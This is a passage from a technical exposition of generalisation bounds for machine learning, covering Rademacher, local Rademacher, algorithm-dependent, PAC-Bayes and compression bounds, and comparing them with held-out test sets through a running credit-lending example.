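Lei and Xie trained networks to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 on 13,007 MNIST images, and aeroplanes from cars on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They repeated each setting with five random seeds and computed the bounds with all constants included. Their own bound was the only one that stayed below 1 at every width, up to $2^{18}$ hidden units for MNIST and $2^{17}$ for CIFAR-10. The largest MNIST network has about 270 million weights, or more than 20,000 for every training image.

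This is progress on overparameterised networks, but the tasks are easy and each has only two labels. A bound between 1/2 and 1 is technically non-vacuous, but random guessing already has an expected error of 1/2. Training also stopped early, once the training error fell below 0.1 or after a fixed number of passes through the data, which helps keep the weights near their starting values.

For transformers, the networks behind current language models, recent Rademacher bounds have mainly improved the rate. Truong studies a single layer, in which each input token can draw on every other token. One earlier bound grew with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and a later one removed this dependence. Truong's bound is also independent of the number of tokens, improves the rate from $(\ln n)/\sqrt n$ to $1/\sqrt n$, and takes account of low-rank weight matrices. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank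 10 has about 20,000 free parameters instead of a million, so its class needs a correspondingly smaller cover. These rates do not show that the bound is below 1 for any trained model, and language models have many such layers. Truong also reports that his earlier bound for convolutional networks is non-vacuous when there are only a few classes of images.

### Where the looseness comes from

The most basic reason the bounds exceed the measured gaps is that a uniform bound has to cover the worst member of the class. For CIFAR-10 networks, the class includes ones that memorise, so the bound is 100 percentage points, while Inception's gap is 14. A better estimate of the complexity would not lower the bound, because the complexity is 1/2. Lei and Xie prove a lower bound for a class of networks with separate limits on the two layers, and it nearly matches their upper bound unless the weights can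 hardly move. For that class too, a much smaller bound would need a smaller class or a different method.

Norm products are the main problem in deep networks. Multiplying the spectral norms assumes that every layer receives its input in the direction it stretches most. In the network with random starting weights, this overstates the typical stretch by a factor of almost 700, and multiplying Frobenius norms overstates it by a factor of more than 100 million. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) separate repeated rescaling from the effect of the nonlinear units. After the first layer, they cap the sum of the absolute weights entering each hidden unit at 1, so that hidden layers cannot keep amplifying one another. For ReLU networks with a single input, adding any number of layers then enlarges the class by at most a fixed factor. This suggests that much of the growth with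 depth in other bounds comes from how they measure the weights.

The contraction rule does not account for where the examples' margins lie. For the ramp in the margin bound, it uses the slope $1/\gamma$ everywhere, but the ramp is flat for margins above $\gamma$, where most training examples of a well-fitted network lie. If every network in the class gave every example a margin above $\gamma$, all the losses would be 0 and so would their complexity, but the rule would still give a bound of $1/\gamma$ times the complexity of the scores.

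Constant factors can make a computed bound much looser, even though they play a minor role in the theory. Symmetrisation introduces a factor of 2, which was enough to make the Rademacher bound worse than the union bound for 1,000 classifiers. The chaining inequality of Bartlett and colleagues introduces a further factor of 12. Because the complexity term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, making up for a factor of 12 takes 144 times as much data.

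## Tighter bounds from smaller classes and from other methods

Excluding classifiers that training would never return can tighten a uniform bound, provided we can specify in advance, or prove afterwards, which ones those are.

### Local Rademacher complexity

Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, take the supremum only over functions of small variance. For losses between 0 and 1 the variance never exceeds the risk, so it is enough to limit the risk to some number $r$. The local Rademacher complexity is

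$$\mathbb E\sup_{f\in F,\;L(f)\le r}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_if(z_i).$$

Small variance also allows a smaller sampling term. McDiarmid's inequality does not depend on the variance, but Michel Talagrand's concentration inequality does. With $x=\ln(1/\delta)$, it replaces the sampling term $\sqrt{x/(2n)}$ with $\sqrt{2rx/n}$ plus a term of order $x/n$.

The lender doesn't know the risk of the chosen classifier, so where does $r$ come from? Let $\psi(r)$ be an upper bound on the local complexity, and leave constants and chance aside for the moment. If the classifier makes no training errors, its risk equals its gap and is at most $\psi(1)$. It therefore belongs to the smaller class with $r=\psi(1)$, so its risk is at most $\psi(\psi(1))$, and so on. The limits fall towards a number $r^*$ with

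$$\psi(r^*)=r^*.$$

There is exactly one positive solution if $\psi$ is not zero everywhere and is "sub-root", meaning that $\psi(r)$ never decreases and $\psi(r)/\sqrt r$ never increases as $r$ grows.

Credit-score cut-offs are a simple case. Suppose that scores vary continuously and one cut-off, $t^*$, classifies everyone correctly. Any other cut-off is wrong about exactly the people between itself and $t^*$. The cut-offs with risk at most $r$ are those close to $t^*$ on either side, with about $2nr$ examples between the two extremes. The signed sums are now two random walks that start at $t^*$ and move outwards. The mean of the higher of their two peaks is at most the square root of the total number of steps, so

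$$\psi(r)=\frac{\sqrt{2nr}}n=\sqrt{\frac{2r}n},\qquad r^*=\frac2n.$$

At ten thousand examples, the repeated substitution gives 0.014, 0.0017, 0.0006 and 0.0003, and approaches 0.0002. The ordinary complexity of the cut-offs is 0.008.

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues makes this rigorous at a considerable price. For losses between 0 and 1 and any $K>1$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$, every $f\in F$ satisfies

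$$L(f)\le\frac K{K-1}\hat L_n(f)+704\,K\,r^*+\frac{x(11+26K)}n.$$

With no training errors and $K$ just above 1, this limits the risk of the lender's cut-off to about $1{,}519/n$ for $\delta=0.05$. That is 15% at ten thousand examples, compared with 2.8% from the standard bound, and the local bound is better only above about 290,000 examples. The local bound is loose because its constants are large, since the true rate is $1/n$. A cut-off without training errors can have risk above $\varepsilon$ only if no example falls within a share $\varepsilon$ of the population on one side of $t^*$. This has probability at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon}$, which limits the risk to $3.7/n$, or 0.04% at ten thousand examples. Bartlett and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, but they reduce 704 to 6 when $\psi$ also bounds the complexity of the scaled-down functions $\alpha f$, with $\alpha$ between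 0 and 1.

For a class of VC dimension $d$, $r^*$ is of order $d\ln(n/d)/n$. Linear functions of $d$ features with bounded weights have $\psi(r)=\sqrt{2dr/n}$, so $r^*=2d/n$. With infinitely many features, $r^*$ can still be of order $\ln n/n$ if the data vary mostly in a few directions and the variation falls off exponentially in the rest.

Without further assumptions, the fast rate disappears if even the best classifier makes errors. If $L^*$ is the lowest risk in the class, empirical risk minimisation has an excess risk of order $\sqrt{L^*r^*}+r^*$, which for fixed $L^*>0$ shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, apart from logarithms. To recover a rate near $1/n$, we compare each classifier with the best one and require the variance of the difference between their losses to be at most a constant times the difference between their risks. Squared error meets this condition when the predictors are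 bounded and form a convex class.

In classification, whether the condition holds depends on the labels. Suppose that every applicant's chance of repaying is at least 90% or at most 10%, and that the class contains the best possible rule. A rule that disagrees with the best one about a share $p$ of applicants then has a risk at least $0.8p$ higher, and the variance of the difference between their losses is at most $p$, so the condition holds with constant 1.25. If many applicants have a chance of repaying near 50%, a rule can disagree with the best one about all of them and have hardly any more risk, so the condition fails. The lender cannot check this from the labels alone, because each applicant repays or defaults only once.

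Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization*, obtained bounds on the excess risk that have the right order in $n$ in many examples, and used them to choose between classes. Some of these bounds can be computed from the data. The technique remains standard for proving rates, and *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) and *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) both rely on it.

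### The classifiers that one algorithm can return

Localised bounds still do not depend on how the learner searches the class. Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, replace the class with the possible outputs of one training algorithm. The standard proof requires a class fixed before the data are drawn, and they avoid this requirement by using the ghost sample.

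Take the training sample and a ghost sample of the same size. For each position $i$, a coin decides which of the two examples $z_i$ and $z_i'$ to use, so there are $2^n$ mixed samples. Let $\hat F$ be the set of loss functions that the algorithm returns on these mixed samples. Swapping $z_i$ with $z_i'$ changes what the algorithm returns, but leaves the set $\hat F$ as it was, so symmetrisation goes through. The expected gap of the algorithm's output is at most

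$$2\,\mathbb E\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\hat F).$$

For losses between 0 and 1, the generalisation gap is also at most four times the largest value that $\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\hat F)$ can take, plus $\sqrt{8\ln(2/\delta)/n}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. McDiarmid's inequality does not help here because one new example may change the output completely.

The bound can be exact, as it is for a look-up table. Suppose everyone has label 1, features vary continuously, and the algorithm memorises its training examples and predicts 0 for everyone else. On the training sample, each output in $\hat F$ is right where the coin kept the original example and wrong elsewhere. Together, the outputs produce every pattern of losses, so the complexity is 1/2 and the bound on the expected gap is 1, which equals the true gap.

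Nobody can compute $\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\hat F)$ directly, since that would take $2^n$ training runs and a second sample. (Anyone who had the second sample could use it as a test set.) The user has to know something about the algorithm that limits the number of different outputs. If the output depends on only $k$ of the examples, as with a support vector machine that has at most $k$ support vectors, there are at most $\binom{2n}k$ outputs, and Massart's lemma gives

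$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\hat F)\le\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(2en/k)}{2n}}.$$

For $k=10$ and ten thousand examples this is 0.066, so the expected gap is at most 13 percentage points. The high-probability version allows 32.

Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each randomly chosen example, needs a different argument. Suppose the loss, as a function of the weights, curves upwards everywhere, with curvature between $\alpha>0$ and $\beta$. With a suitable step size, each update then multiplies the distance between any two weight vectors by at most $\gamma=\sqrt{1-\alpha/\beta}$. The effect of earlier updates therefore shrinks, and up to a tiny error the result depends only on the last $m$ updates. These updates can use at most $2^m$ possible sequences of examples, regardless of the number of weights. For $\gamma=0.9$, ten thousand examples and weights confined to a region of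 diameter 1, $m=94$ is enough, and the high-probability bound on the gap is about 38 points. For $\gamma=0.99$, $m$ rises to 986 and the bound is vacuous. Neural networks don't meet the curvature condition, although Sachs and colleagues note that the argument extends to losses that meet it piece by piece.

They also bound the complexity by the fractal dimension of the set of outputs, which describes how fast the number of balls needed to cover the set grows as the balls shrink. Earlier bounds of this kind had an extra term, which can be infinite, for the information the outputs carry about the sample.

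### Distance from the starting weights

For neural networks it is easier to measure how far training moved the weights than to count its possible results. The non-vacuous bound of Lei and Xie for networks with one hidden layer uses the path norm $\kappa$, which adds up each unit's movement times the size of its output weight. For inputs of length 1, two labels and ReLU units, the complexity of networks with path norm at most $\kappa$ is at most

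$$A_0+\frac{\kappa\,(2+\sqrt5+c_m s)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $A_0$ depends on the hidden units' outputs before training and on the size of the output weights. The factor $c_m$ grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the width. The number $s$, between 0 and 1, is close to 1 if the inputs nearly all point in the same direction.

The proof groups the units by how far they moved. Those that barely moved form one group, and the rest fall into shells whose radius doubles from one to the next. Within a shell, all the distances agree up to a factor of 2, so dividing by the distance leaves functions whose complexity doesn't depend on the distance. Taking the union over all shells and units then contributes only the logarithm in $c_m$ to the bound.

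For the largest MNIST network of Lei and Xie, with $2^{18}$ hidden units and 13,007 images, each unit of $\kappa$ adds between 0.07 and about 0.28 to the bound on the gap, depending on $s$. A path norm of 10 could therefore make the bound vacuous. They report the bound's values only as curves. The user needn't fix a limit on $\kappa$ beforehand, because the final bound covers all whole-number limits, with $\kappa+1$ in place of $\kappa$. The starting weights must not depend on the training data, so if a network was pretrained on the same examples, the distance it moves from the pretrained weights gives no valid bound.

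### The complexity of a single update

Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, also adjust Rademacher complexity to the algorithm, but they apply it to one step of training. An optimiser computes the average gradient $h$ on a batch of $B$ examples and turns it into an update $u$. Plain gradient descent uses $u=h$, while the widely used optimiser Adam rescales each coordinate using past gradients. Let $g$ be the true expected gradient, $\xi(z)$ the error of the gradient on one example, and $U$ the set of updates that the optimiser could make. The algorithmically adjusted directional complexity is

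$$\mathfrak R^{\mathrm{dir}}=\mathbb E\sup_{u\in U}\Big|\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B\sigma_i\,\xi(z_i)^\top u\Big|.$$

If $|\xi(z)^\top u|$ never exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\sup_{u\in U}\big|(h-g)^\top u\big|\le2\,\mathfrak R^{\mathrm{dir}}+M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}B}.$$

This, together with a limit on the curvature of the loss, gives a lower bound on how much one update reduces the expected loss. It does not bound the generalisation gap of the trained network. The batch has to be fresh, and $U$ has to be fixed before the batch is drawn. If the batches come from a fixed training set, the theorem bounds only the reduction in loss on that training set.

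Rana and colleagues computed the complexity exactly in a regression problem with three weights and four possible data points. In six settings, the optimiser with the lower average complexity also had the lower average loss at 86.5% to 98.4% of the steps. This agreement is less impressive because they chose the settings in which the two rankings had agreed late in preliminary runs. They also fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.3 70B with a rule that compared gradient descent and Adam every ten steps by their measured progress minus an estimated complexity penalty. After 100 updates the loss was 1.087 nats per token, compared with 1.167 for Adam alone and 1.294 for gradient descent alone. These are averages over five runs without error bars, and the rule is a heuristic that the theorem does not cover.

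### PAC-Bayes bounds and restricted mixtures

Mixtures offer another way to shrink a class. All mixtures together are as complex as the classifiers in them, but the complexity can be far lower for mixtures that stay close to a prior $P$, a distribution over classifiers chosen before seeing the data. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)},$$

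with densities in place of probabilities for continuous distributions. It is 0 if $Q=P$ and large if $Q$ concentrates on classifiers that $P$ made very unlikely.

In 2008 Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari bounded the Rademacher complexity of the mixtures with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\kappa$. A short proof starts from an inequality that holds for every function $\varphi$ of the classifier and every $Q$:

$$\mathbb E_Q\,\varphi\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_P\,e^{\varphi}.$$

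Subtract 1/2 from all losses, which leaves the complexity unchanged, and let $\varphi$ be $\lambda$ times the signed average of a classifier's losses. The right-hand side no longer contains $Q$ except through the divergence, so it also limits the supremum over all the allowed mixtures. Averaging over the signs, as in the proof of Massart's lemma, gives a complexity of at most $\kappa/\lambda+\lambda/(8n)$. The best $\lambda$ makes this

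$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{2n}}.$$

The size of the base class no longer appears in the formula. With a uniform prior over $N$ classifiers, every mixture has a divergence of at most $\ln N$, and substituting that value gives Massart's bound for centred losses.

Bounds of this type are called PAC-Bayes bounds, and David McAllester proved the first ones in the late 1990s without Rademacher complexity. In a later version, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every mixture satisfies

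$$L(Q)\le\hat L_n(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With ten thousand examples, $\delta=0.05$ and a divergence of 50, the PAC-Bayes margin is 5.4 percentage points. Putting the complexity $\sqrt{\kappa/(2n)}$ into the standard theorem gives 11.2 points. Most of the difference comes from symmetrisation, as it did for the 1,000 classifiers. The PAC-Bayes proof avoids that step by applying the inequality for $\varphi$ directly to the gaps.

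For networks the prior is often a cloud of normal noise with standard deviation $s$ around the starting weights $w_0$. If $Q$ is the same cloud around the trained weights $w$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

This bound also depends on the distance from the starting point, measured in units of the noise. More noise makes the bound smaller as long as the noisy networks still classify the training data well, which they do where the loss is flat. The bound gives no guarantee for a single network, because without noise the divergence from a continuous prior is infinite.

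### From digits to language models

Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in 2017 to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. One network had 600 hidden units and about 471,000 weights. They trained it in the usual way, then adjusted the mean and noise level of every weight to make the bound as small as possible. The resulting mixture had a divergence of about 5,100 from the prior and an error of 2.8% on the training images. The bound on its risk was 16.1%, and its test error was 3.4%. They used a form of the theorem that is tighter at low error rates. The square-root form above would give a bound of about 24%.

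Compression gives a bound for a single network. Agree on a code before seeing the data, and let the prior give weight $2^{-C}$ to a network whose description takes $C$ bits. A mixture with all its weight on that network then has divergence $C\ln2$, and an ordinary union bound with unequal weights limits the gap to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bound limits the generalisation gap to 50 percentage points only if the network's description fits into about 4.5 kilobytes. An uncompressed network with a million weights takes about four megabytes.

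Language models are trained on far more data. In 2023 Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for them. They trained a model with the 124-million-weight architecture of the smallest GPT-2, but restricted changes in its weights to a small random subspace so that they compressed well. The bound on the loss was about 12.1 bits per token, while guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens gives 15.6. They treated whole documents as the independent examples. The following year they used individual tokens as the examples instead, with an inequality for dependent data, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights.

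Counting tokens makes the compression formula more useful. If a model has 20 training tokens for every weight and each weight compresses to 4 bits, the margin on next-token error is 26 percentage points, whatever the model's size. In 2025 Finzi and colleagues found that the bound improves with scale even at a fixed ratio of weights to tokens, because the variance of the loss falls and compressing the weights loses less accuracy. The guarantee applies only to hypothetical new draws of the next token after each passage of the training text, not to new documents.

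### A held-out test set

After training, a test set usually gives a better guarantee than any of these methods. If Dziugaite and Roy's mixture misclassifies 340 of 10,000 test images, with a fresh network drawn for each image, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its risk at 4.6% with 95% confidence, and an exact binomial calculation bounds it at about 3.7%. The PAC-Bayes bound was 16.1%. A test set can also bound the risk of the original network, with no noise added to its weights.

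A lender with 10,000 records could set aside 2,000 for testing and train on the other 8,000. The table compares the resulting margin with those in the earlier examples, all at 95% confidence.

| Bound | What the example assumes | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bound | the class is all cut-offs | 2.8 |
| Local complexity | cut-offs, no training errors, one cut-off is perfect | 15 |
| Algorithm-dependent | the output depends on 10 examples | 32 |
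| Algorithm-dependent | gradient descent with $\gamma=0.9$ | 38 |
| PAC-Bayes | a divergence of 50 from the prior | 5.4 |
| Test set of 2,000 | nothing about the classifier | 2.7 |

Even for cut-offs, one of the simplest classes, the bound from 2,000 test records is as tight as the uniform bound from all 10,000 records. For a neural network, the test-set bound is much tighter than the uniform bound.

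A test set also reveals the generalisation gap in the constructed examples where people respond. In the example with 100,000 people, the lender's classifier makes no training errors, but the lender should expect at least 198 errors among 200 new people. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the new people however complex the strategic loss class is, and also when they respond to the weights of a mixture. But an error in the model of how people respond affects the test as much as the training. A trial deployment does not need the model, if people respond to the trial as they will to the actual deployment.

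A bound computed before testing still has uses that a test set doesn't. Before anyone applies, the lender can use the standard bound to work out how much data to collect. By that bound, limiting the gap of every cut-off to one point takes about 80,000 applicants. When examples are very scarce, as in a study of a rare disease, it may be better to train on all of them and accept a wider margin of error. An algorithm can also minimise a PAC-Bayes bound during training, whereas a test set used to guide training no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the error.

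Choosing between classifiers by their test results brings the original problem back. If the lender tries 1,000 classifiers on the same 2,000 records and keeps the best, the margin has to hold for all 1,000, so the union bound raises it from 2.7 to 5.0 points. If each new classifier depends on the previous ones' results, the count has to include every classifier the lender might have tried had those results been different.
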